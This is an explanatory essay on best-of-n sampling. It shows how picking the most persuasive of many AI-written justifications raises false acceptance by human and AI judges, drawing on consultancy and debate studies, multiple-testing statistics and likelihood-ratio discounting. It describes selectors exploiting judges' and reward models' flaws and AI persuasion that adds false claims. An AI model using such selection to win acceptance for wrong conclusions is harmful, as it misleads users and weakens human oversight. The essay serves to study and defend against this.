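# Correcting a Judge's Acceptance for the Number of Justifications an AI Generated

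## What changes when an AI shows only the best of many justifications?

A language model can write many justifications for the same conclusion, and whoever runs it can show a reader only the one most likely to persuade. The reader can't tell from that argument whether it was the only one written or was chosen from a hundred. People who rely on AI advice accept or reject a conclusion largely by how good the argument for it seems. A standard that works well enough for a single argument lets through more wrong conclusions when the argument was chosen from many. Statisticians face a similar problem, because a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty will almost certainly give one if a researcher repeats it often enough. They therefore require stronger evidence from each test when there are more tests. A similar remedy for arguments would be to tell the reader how many the AI wrote, so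 the reader can discount the one shown.

### A borrower, a clause and an AI

Clause 12 of a loan agreement requires the borrower to send the lender accounts every quarter. It ends with "The Borrower's total liability under this clause shall not exceed the principal." An AI argues that this caps everything the borrower could ever owe the lender. She runs a bakery and is not a lawyer, and she must accept or reject the claim before she signs. Suppose the claim is wrong because the words "under this clause" limit the cap to what she owes for late accounts, leaving default interest and the lender's legal costs uncapped.

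The generator is the AI that writes the justifications, and each justification it writes is a candidate, whether or not anybody reads it. A selector, which can be a second model, a numerical score or a person, picks the candidate that goes to the borrower. The borrower is the judge, who reads the justification and accepts or rejects its conclusion. A false acceptance occurs when she accepts a wrong conclusion. The candidate count, n, is the number of candidates the generator wrote before one reached her.

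Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) combined all of these roles in one experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In a setup called consultancy, a model that had read a long story argued for one answer to a question about it, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, before a judge who had not read the story. The model wrote up to sixteen versions of an argument, and a preference model instructed to look for what the judge would approve chose among them. The judge's accuracy fell as the consultants grew more persuasive. Judges can also be AI models. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the advocates' arguments swayed every AI judge of legal disputes to some extent. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI judges on average rejected wrong answers less often when a plausible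 explanation came with them.

Showing only the best answer can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. A company that sells a contract-reading assistant may only want to give its customers the best of several answers. But if its scoring model learned from the ratings of customers who are not lawyers, the model will tend to favor answers that convince non-lawyers.

### How one prompt yields twenty arguments

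A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Early draws influence later ones. For example, a justification that opens with "The total liability" will probably go on to argue from the wording, while one that opens with "Lenders usually" will probably argue from commercial practice. Developers adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the text should repeat exactly, but in practice commercial services vary even then.

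Best-of-n sampling uses this variety. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, call the method widely used and define it as drawing N responses independently from the model, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. A reward model is a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer, or which are correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Because the draws are independent, a provider with spare capacity can make them all at once, and the user waits little longer than for a single answer. Each further candidate adds less than the one before, so many newer versions stop as soon as a candidate scores above a threshold, which means that n isn't fixed beforehand and differs from prompt to prompt.

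Generating twenty justifications and showing only the best is also cheap for an AI, compared with paying a lawyer to write twenty opinions and discard nineteen. A justification of 300 words, the limit Khan and colleagues set for each of a consultant's arguments, takes roughly 400 tokens. Twenty of them cost 32 cents at the $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, or 8 cents at the $10 that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Sol. Feeding a 10,000-token contract to the Anthropic model twenty times adds about 12 cents, because repeat readings cost a fraction of the first. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before each draft, that adds another $4.

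According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), generating more candidates improves the answer only if the candidates differ enough and the selector is reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that when the reward model has flaws, generating more candidates makes it easier to find a response that exploits them. A non-lawyer's sense of a good legal argument is also flawed, so if the selector imitates it, each additional candidate is another chance to produce an argument whose flaws the non-lawyer would miss.

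### Multiple comparisons

Suppose that 5% of the justifications the generator might write for the wrong reading of clause 12 would convince the borrower. If it writes one and shows it to her, she accepts the wrong reading with a probability of 5%. If it writes twenty, each has a 95% chance of being one that would leave her unconvinced, and the chance that all twenty are of that kind is 0.95^20, or about 36%, provided they are independent. So the chance that at least one would convince her is

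1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, do the same calculation for a study that compares the activity of twenty genes between patients and controls at the usual 5% level, and get the same answer. With a hundred tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, or multiple testing. The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of tests, even though the error rate of each test stays the same. Drug regulators face this problem when a trial measures several outcomes and success on any one of them would count as success for the drug. In a worked example in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, each outcome alone has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the drug. The chance that at least one outcome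 does so is about 5% with two independent outcomes and about 22% with ten.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that multiple tests need a correction only when a researcher will accept a joint claim if at least one test succeeds. Someone who tests twenty separate claims and judges each by its own test has no inflated error rate on any of them. Best-of-n needs a correction because one persuasive justification is enough for the claim to be accepted. If the AI writes one justification for each of twenty different claims about the loan agreement and shows the borrower all twenty, it has one chance to persuade her of each claim. If it writes twenty justifications for its reading of clause 12 and shows her only the best, it has had twenty chances to produce one that persuades her of that reading.

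The Bonferroni correction divides the overall error rate a researcher will tolerate by the number of tests. With twenty tests and a 5% limit, each test has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. The Šidák correction sets the threshold at 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/20), about 0.256%, which makes the overall rate exactly 5% when the tests are independent. The figures below assume a 5% chance per candidate and a 5% overall limit.

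| Candidates (n) | Chance that at least one would convince | Bonferroni threshold | Šidák threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.512% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 0.256% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 0.0513% |

The two thresholds hardly differ. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) explains that Bonferroni's holds however the tests depend on one another, while Šidák's can let through too many errors, roughly speaking when the results are negatively correlated. Critics find Bonferroni too conservative, particularly with many tests, and *Etymologia* (2015) notes that it increases the risk of missing something real. The borrower would then be more likely to reject correct readings of her contract.

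The 64% is the chance that at least one of the twenty candidates would convince the borrower. She reads only one, so she accepts the wrong reading 64% of the time only if the selector always finds a convincing candidate when there is one. A selector that picked at random would leave her at 5%. How good real selectors are is an open question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. (Landesberg calls the scoring model a judge, but it corresponds to the selector here.) Its picks captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. A selector with the same shortfall would raise the borrower's false acceptances to about 17%, more than three times her usual rate. When GPT-5 compared answers in pairs, on an easier task with only two candidates, the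 share rose to 61%, which would put the borrower at about 41%. Landesberg measured quality and not persuasiveness, so these conversions only illustrate how much the borrower's error rate depends on the selector. If the judge is an AI model, the selector can be a copy of it, and then it should seldom miss a convincing candidate.

### Where the comparison with statistical tests is loose

A significance test guarantees a maximum false positive rate. Its result is a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time, and the researcher chooses that threshold before looking at the data. The borrower has no such guarantee, because her 5% is an assumption. Someone could estimate the figure by showing her many claims that a lawyer had already settled, but it would change with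 another judge, another kind of contract or a more fluent generator. She also couldn't carry out a Bonferroni correction, since she has no way to lower her rate from 5% to 0.25%. Rubin warns that error rates cover chance variation in sampling but not mistakes of theory and method, and this warning applies with more force here than in statistics. The fault in the AI's case for the cap is a misreading of three words, and chance affects only how noticeable that misreading is in a given draft.

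The candidates also share a model, a prompt and a contract. Their random draws may be independent, but some wrong claims are easier to argue for than others. Suppose nine of ten wrong claims can't be made convincing by any draft, while half of all drafts for the tenth would succeed. The average chance of success per draft is 5%, but with twenty drafts per claim, the judge would accept about 10% of the wrong claims, rather than the 64% expected if every draft independently had a 5% chance.

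The borrower has one advantage over the reader of a p-value, which is that she can check parts of the argument herself. A p-value of 0.03 looks the same whether it came from a single test or was the smallest of twenty. But the borrower can compare the AI's quotation of clause 12 with the contract and see whether the words "under this clause" are missing. If they are, the number of candidates no longer matters. She can't check whether a court would read the cap narrowly, so she has to judge that step by how the argument sounds, which is what selecting for persuasiveness improves.

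### What a disclosed count leaves open

If a line under the AI's argument reads "best of 20", someone still has to work out how much less weight the argument deserves than if it had been the only one. The 64% alone isn't enough to calculate this, because choosing the best of twenty also makes the judge more likely to accept a correct reading of the contract. Her acceptance is informative only to the extent that she accepts correct and incorrect readings at different rates.

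No formula for the discount can verify the reported count. The company that runs the AI supplies that number and has a reason to understate it, because "best of 2" looks better than "best of 20". The borrower never sees the nineteen discarded drafts, and a single request to the model may not reveal the total either. OpenAI's programming interface has a setting, also called n, that returns several answers to one prompt and bills for all of them, but according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, newer models don't support it. A developer who wants twenty candidates from a newer model can send the same prompt twenty times, and each request looks like an ordinary request for one answer.

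Even with a sound rule and an accurate count, the borrower might judge the argument as she would have without them, or she might take "best of 20" as a sign of thoroughness and trust the argument more.

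## How much does picking the best justification raise acceptance of wrong answers?

The borrower's 64% assumes a 5% chance per draft and a perfect selector. In experiments, AI judges accept a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often, on average, when it comes with a plausible justification than when it comes alone. Showing an AI judge the best of several justifications misleads it further if it sees only one side. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this second effect for human judges.

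### The effect of having a justification at all

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* isolates the first effect by keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text that comes with it. Its 14 judges, AI models that can read both images and text, assessed answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures in which models tend to see things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 wrong and 84 correct, and the explanations, which were about 90 words long. The table gives the average acceptance rates.

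| Text that came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |
| Empty explanation | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| Explanation of a different question | 25.5% | 46.0% |

The justifications raised acceptance of correct answers almost as much as acceptance of wrong ones. The judges accepted answers more readily overall, with no clear change in how well they told wrong answers from correct ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone does not reflect most of the change.

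The empty explanation was a fixed paragraph about carefully examining the image and weighing the relevant factors, with nothing about the question. It made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. So the increase in acceptance seems to require text that supports the particular answer.

Justifications also overturned confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when a plausible explanation was added and 10% when the empty explanation was added. The 10% is a fair estimate of how often a verdict flips for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as the shuffled order of the options, so the argument itself accounts for about 26–29 points. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, persuasive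 arguments cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

The effect of adding an explanation varied widely between judges. The eight open-source models rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers when an explanation came with them, and four of the six commercial models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer. The other two commercial models rejected more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers on their own, between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible explanation, and 69.8% with an empty one, so the content of an explanation seems to have had little effect on its decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28% to between 34% and 39% because it got better at telling wrong answers from correct ones when text came with them. On a second set of questions, though, plausible explanations misled Luna too. Instructing judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect was uneven. Gemma 3-12B rejected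 22.7 points more wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected one point fewer.

Whether one-sided advice does harm overall depends on how much the judge already knew. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the human judges, who hadn't read the story, answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 78% after hearing a consultant, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The AI judges improved from 48% to 54%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 84% and fell to 77% after one-sided advice. Judges that began with the right answer dropped from 92% to 75%, while those that began with the wrong one rose only from 11% to 21%.

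AI advice can also make people less accurate when they already know something about the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 after an AI consultant had argued for one side. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial position. The borrower knows little about loan agreements, so she is more like the people who hadn't read the story. She may well gain from AI advice on average while still accepting many wrong readings.

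### The added effect of choosing the most persuasive one

Asking for a persuasive argument is different from selecting the most persuasive of several. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested persuasive arguments that used 41 techniques, including threats, flattery and expert endorsement. On average, they worked no better than a plain justification. The techniques that added the most rhetoric were no more effective than the rest, and which techniques worked varied widely between judges. A selector can exploit these differences by picking the argument that works best on a particular judge for a particular question.

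Each judge in that study read 82 persuasive arguments for every answer, and the 70.1% in the table is an average over all of them. A perfect selector would do at least as well, since only one of the 82 would need to persuade the judge. The researchers plan to publish their outputs, so someone could get a best-of-82 acceptance rate for AI judges without a new experiment by counting how often at least one argument succeeded.

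Khan and colleagues varied the number of candidates, n, and found that the judge's accuracy fell as n rose. The selector and the judge in these tests were both GPT-4-Turbo, and neither had access to the story, so the selector was close to a copy of the judge.

A little algebra shows what this means for false acceptances. Let a be the share of correct answers the judge accepts after hearing a consultant argue for them, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Consultants argued for each about equally often, so

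accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b).

If selection had raised a and b equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. It fell, so b must have risen more than a did. At best-of-16, the AI judges were right 54% of the time, so they accepted correct answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models, after training on human feedback, already argued well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, which left arguments for wrong answers more room to improve.

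GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond 16 candidates, although the test with 32 also used a higher temperature, which may have made the drafts too erratic. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote lowered accuracy by up to half a point, presumably because the same argument misled the judge each time.

Picking each side's best argument had the opposite effect in debate, where two copies of a model argue for opposing answers before one judge. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the correct answer gained more. When each side showed the best of 16 arguments, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and people reached 88%. This result may not hold for every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, which was no clear improvement on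 one-sided advice. The borrower also gets no opposing argument unless someone asks an AI to write one.

The people in the experiment by Khan and colleagues saw only arguments chosen from 16. Their 78% accuracy means they accepted correct answers 56 points more often than wrong ones, a much larger gap than the AI judges had. A tool that marked which quotations really came from the story may have helped. In tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations. It was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the prose around the quotations misled the judges. The researchers didn't show people unselected arguments, so we can't tell from the 78% how much selection lowered their accuracy.

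### Selection tested on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the effects of selected and unselected text on people's political opinions, which often have no correct answer. British adults discussed an issue with an AI that tried to move them toward a set position, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. In some conversations the AI wrote a single reply at each turn. In others it wrote at least 12, or 20 in a later experiment, and a selector sent the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. The selector was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to make this prediction using 56,283 earlier conversations.

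With open-source Llama models, selection moved opinions 2.32 points further and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For the smaller of the two models, the total effect of a conversation rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a version of GPT-4o many times its size.

The selector seems to have favored replies with more factual claims, and some of the extra claims were false. The false claims themselves don't appear to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better.

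Selection increased persuasion much less, by 0.63 points on average, with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models may write more consistent replies, which would give the selector less to choose from. A count of 20 therefore matters less if the drafts are paraphrases of one argument. A low count also doesn't guarantee mild persuasion, because instructing a model to fill its replies with facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points further than a basic instruction to persuade, about as much as choosing among a dozen replies from a Llama model.

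The selector's training on human reactions probably mattered, because untrained selectors are poor at this. When GPT-5 scored four answers in Landesberg's test, it picked the best one 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. Selection is also harder with larger sets. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI selectors were worse at finding the one sound piece of research among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed one.

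Predicting what will convince a person is harder still. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), AI models' judgments of which arguments would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with what had changed people's minds. The models gave too much weight to staying on topic and sounding credible, and too little to novelty and emotional appeal. Experts also disagree about which arguments are persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two law graduates picked the same argument as more persuasive in 100 of 180 pairs, where chance would have produced about 90 matches. A company that used an off-the-shelf model to choose arguments for the borrower would probably miss many that would have convinced her. It would miss fewer if it trained the model on the reactions of thousands of customers like her.

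### Trying until a checker accepts

An AI can also keep writing until something passes a check, instead of choosing from a finished set. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this method with computer programs. The AI writes programs until one passes a short set of tests, which serve as the judge. Some faulty programs pass, and a much longer set of tests reveals these false acceptances. This AI can change its answer at every attempt, unlike the borrower's AI, which argues for one fixed reading.

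Suppose that each attempt at a task has probability c of being correct and passing, and probability w of being wrong and passing. With enough attempts, one will pass. The chance that it is wrong is w / (c + w), however many attempts it took, so extra computing power can't raise accuracy above c / (c + w).

When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, more attempts make the results worse. In a made-up example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt at an easy task has a 50% chance of being correct and passing, and a 1% chance of being wrong and passing. For a hard task, the chances are 1% and 4%. The last column scores a correct program as 1 and a faulty one as −4.

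| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Accepted programs that are wrong | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 9% | +0.16 |
| 2 | 43% | 11% | +0.20 |
| 5 | 60% | 17% | +0.10 |
| 10 | 70% | 24% | −0.15 |
| No limit | 100% | 41% | −1.05 |

The tests are as strict on the tenth attempt as on the first. The share of wrong programs rises because the AI finishes most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are almost all on hard tasks, where most of the programs that pass are faulty. In this example, the AI should stop after two attempts.

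Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with 200 programs for each task. When they set the harm from a faulty program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across their experiments the best limit was often below 10, and it was zero when errors were harmful enough. The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions in that their false acceptances rose only slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Weaker models' passing programs were also more often faulty, so a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts.

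These models are old, but later work supports the main finding. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false acceptances on three sets of programming tasks, and refined it for checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) separates two limits that earlier work tended to treat as one. Extra samples stop helping software that returns the model's most common answer once that answer is clear. When a checker chooses the answer instead, extra samples keep adding chances of a correct attempt, and the limit is whether the checker can recognize one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most research on best-of-n had assumed an accurate checker.

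The borrower catches errors much less reliably than a set of software tests. If the AI is arguing for a wrong reading of clause 12, c is zero, and any draft she accepts counts as a false acceptance. Across many customers and clauses, an assistant that rewrote until the customer agreed would also use most of its attempts on the claims that are hardest to support.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people accept a wrong conclusion when they see the best of n justifications, for several values of n and with the same questions, AI and selector throughout. This is the most important number for the borrower's case. Khan and colleagues varied n only for AI judges. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of one reply and the best of 12 or 20 on people, but a shift of two points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a rate of false acceptance.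 Going from one candidate to 16 might add three percentage points to the borrower's error rate, or thirty. Results from AI judges can't settle this, because the arguments that persuade them differ from those that persuade people.

The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take questions with known answers, have an AI write 64 justifications each for a correct and a wrong answer to every question, and show different people the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64. They would need to test correct answers too, because selection might raise acceptance of both. Distinguishing a 40% acceptance rate from a 50% rate at the usual statistical standards takes about 390 independent judgments per condition, or roughly 3,100 for all eight conditions. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments during their project.

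## How should a judge who knows the count discount the argument?

When the borrower learns that she has read the best of twenty arguments, she should estimate the probability that the best of twenty would be this good if the AI's reading of clause 12 is right, and the probability if it is wrong. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. To get her new odds, she multiplies this ratio by the odds she gave the reading before she saw the argument. The discount therefore depends on both the count and the quality of the argument. A high count barely weakens an outstanding argument, but it can turn a fairly good one into evidence against its own conclusion.

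### Updating on being shown the argument

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out, and points to a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If the buyer takes every such sign at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything. Yudkowsky's solution is to update on the fact that a speaker with a particular rule for choosing what to say mentioned the stamp, rather than on the stamp alone.

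The essay illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose in advance to report those three flips, the coin is 89% likely to favor heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favors tails produces three or more heads 70% of the time.

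A companion essay, *The bottom line*, argues that once an arguer has written down the conclusion, nothing they add above it can change how likely it is to be true. The blogger dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that for many false claims, an ordinary arguer can't make a convincing argument. Convincing arguments are therefore more likely for true claims, so a convincing argument is evidence that the claim is true. Both points apply to the borrower. The AI would have argued for the cap whatever the contract meant, so she learns nothing from the fact that it did, but she does learn something from how good an argument it found in twenty attempts.

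Applying the principle requires a model of the speaker, and Abram Demski has argued that a fully consistent model can be impossible to compute. Suppose a listener is more than 50% confident that an honest speaker will eventually state every theorem that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic. To be consistent, she must give each of those theorems a probability above 50% even before she hears it. No program can do that for every theorem while also giving each theorem's negation a probability below 50%.

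*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* responds with a more practical case, in which a reader gets her news from two opposing camps of outlets and doesn't know how reliable any of them is. Once one camp persuades her, its outlets will look trustworthy to her and the other camp's will look unreliable. One reply was that approximate updating is feasible as long as no belief is close to certainty. Another was that the reader can often read the law or the court ruling herself.

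Best-of-n is much easier to model than a newspaper, because its selection rule is fixed and a judge who knows n doesn't have to guess anyone's motives.

### The likelihood ratio for the best of n

Suppose each candidate has a score for how convincing the judge would find it, and the selector shows the one with the highest score. Let F0(s) be the probability that a candidate for a wrong conclusion scores below s. Let f0(s) be the density at s, which is the probability of scoring in a narrow band around s divided by the band's width. F1 and f1 are the same quantities for right conclusions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-n with a similar pair of curves, but its correct and incorrect answers compete in one batch, while the borrower's candidates all argue for the same reading.

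For the best of n candidates to score s, one must score s and the other n − 1 must score lower. Any of the n could be the winner, so the density of the best score is n·f1(s)·F1(s)^(n−1) if the conclusion is right and n·f0(s)·F0(s)^(n−1) if it is wrong. Dividing one by the other cancels the leading n:

likelihood ratio = [f1(s) / f0(s)] × [F1(s) / F0(s)]^(n−1)

The first bracket is what the argument would be worth if it were the only one generated. Each discarded candidate then multiplies the result by F1(s)/F0(s). If arguments for right conclusions tend to score higher, a smaller share of them falls below s, so this fraction is less than 1 and every discarded candidate counts against the conclusion.

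The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that the selector ranks them by the same score the judge responds to. If the selector picked at random, only the first bracket would remain, whatever the count.

In this example, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for wrong conclusions and on 1 for right ones. A score of 2 is then higher than about 98% of the candidates' scores for wrong conclusions and 84% of those for right ones. The table assumes that the borrower started with even odds. Its last column gives the score at which the argument should leave her odds unchanged.

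| Candidates (n) | Likelihood ratio at a score of 2 | Probability of being right at a score of 2 | Probability of being right at a score of 3.5 | Score that leaves the odds unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 82% | 95.3% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 71% | 95.1% | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 54% | 95.0% | 1.95 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 21% | 94.7% | 2.28 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 93.7% | 2.67 |

At a score of 2, the argument loses all its value at about eleven candidates and counts against the conclusion after that. At a score of 3.5, fifty candidates lower the probability by less than two percentage points. Nearly every candidate scores below 3.5 whether the conclusion is right or wrong, so the judge learns little from the fact that the other 49 did.

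### Why a mediocre winner counts against its conclusion

The 0.3% is so low because the borrower knows that fifty attempts produced nothing better than a 2. The best of fifty arguments scores 2.25 on average if the conclusion is wrong and 3.25 if it is right. It scores 2 or less 32% of the time if the conclusion is wrong, but only about once in 5,600 times if it is right. An argument scoring 2 would have been good evidence if it had been the only one generated.

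Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this inference on 723 people. A contestant saw five sticks hidden from a judge, each between one and nine inches long, and chose one to show the judge. Some contestants won if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches. A six-inch stick supports that claim at face value, but if the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four are at most six inches long. Participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then took the judge's role. About two-thirds expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence. When these participants saw weak evidence for the contestant's side, their belief in that side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants' belief stayed at 50.1.

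Harris, Corner and Hahn give a related account of being "damned by faint praise". A reference that praises an applicant only for punctuality and politeness can lower the reader's opinion of them, because the reader assumes the writer would have mentioned anything better.

The timing of the drop can seem odd too. In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose confidence rises with each point the arguer makes and falls sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out further points. Similarly, a borrower who read the argument before the count would become 82% confident, then drop to 0.3% if the line below read "best of 50".

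The same reasoning covers an AI that shows several of its best arguments. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) gives an example in which an arguer shows their best four, with scores of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. Scores average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The likelihood ratio for the claim is 2.34 if the arguer had only those four arguments and 1.29 if they had six to choose from. With ten to choose from, it is 0.40, so the four scores together count against the claim even though each is above both averages.

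### A judge who only accepts or rejects

Most people don't score arguments. Suppose the borrower either finds an argument convincing or doesn't, and that a single candidate convinces her 60% of the time when the conclusion is right and 20% when it is wrong. If the selector always finds a convincing candidate when there is one, her acceptance means only that at least one of the n would have convinced her. The likelihood ratio is then

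(1 − 0.4^n) / (1 − 0.8^n).

With one candidate the ratio is 3.0, so at even odds an accepted conclusion is 75% likely to be right. With five candidates the ratio is 1.47 and the probability is 60%. With twenty the ratio is 1.01, and her acceptance is almost no evidence that the conclusion is right, because the AI would find a justification that convinces her for about 99% of wrong conclusions.

Unlike the ratio for scores, this one never falls below 1. An acceptance doesn't show whether the argument barely convinced the borrower or convinced her completely, so it loses the information that would have counted against a mediocre winning argument. A borrower who could rate how convincing she found the argument, even roughly, would get more out of knowing the count.

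Ioannidis derived the same ratio for science in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, for the case where n teams test one hypothesis and at least one reports a significant result. The chance of detecting a real effect replaces the 60%, and the significance level replaces the 20%. With an 80% chance of detection and a 5% significance level, a positive result from a single team has a likelihood ratio of 16. If ten teams test the hypothesis and at least one gets a positive result, the ratio is about 2.5.

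### A stricter threshold

The Šidák correction needs only n and the top end of F0, whereas the full calculation also needs the rest of F0, F1 and the prior odds. In the bell-curve example, the borrower would set a bar that the best of n candidates for a wrong conclusion clears only 5% of the time. That bar is a score of 1.64 for one candidate, 2.57 for ten and 3.08 for fifty.

When the AI's claims are as likely to be right as wrong, the threshold agrees quite well with the likelihood ratio. An argument that just clears the threshold is 76% likely to be right with one candidate, 83% with ten and 85% with fifty. The two methods disagree about arguments just below the threshold, such as a best-of-ten argument that scores 2.3, which fails although it is 73% likely to be right. They also disagree when most of the AI's claims are wrong. If nine in ten are wrong, an argument that just clears the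 threshold for ten candidates is only 35% likely to be right. The threshold doesn't change because it limits the share of wrong conclusions that the borrower accepts, not the share of her acceptances that are wrong.

A judge who can only say yes or no has no score threshold to raise. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a workaround for automated checkers, which is to check each candidate many times and take the majority verdict. If each check wrongly accepts an invalid candidate at most a third of the time, then 18·log(M/δ) checks per candidate keep the chance of any false acceptance among M candidates below δ. For twenty candidates and a 5% limit, 109 checks per candidate are enough.

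The checks have to be independent, though, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. If most wrong answers fool most judges, taking a majority vote increases false acceptances. An argument that ignores the words "under this clause" might well fool most people who aren't lawyers, so asking a hundred of them wouldn't help the borrower.

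### Subtracting the expected maximum

Investors have a similar problem with trading strategies. They test a strategy on past prices and summarize the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by how much the returns vary. Anyone who tests enough worthless strategies will find one with a high Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. It compares the best strategy with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies without skill would be expected to reach:

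SR0 = √V × [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of values falls, and γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718 are mathematical constants. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR0)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g3·SR + (g4 − 1)/4·SR²) ),

where SR is the strategy's own Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns it rests on, and g3 and g4 measure how lopsided and how prone to extremes those returns are. The result is a probability, and a strategy usually has to reach 0.95 to pass.

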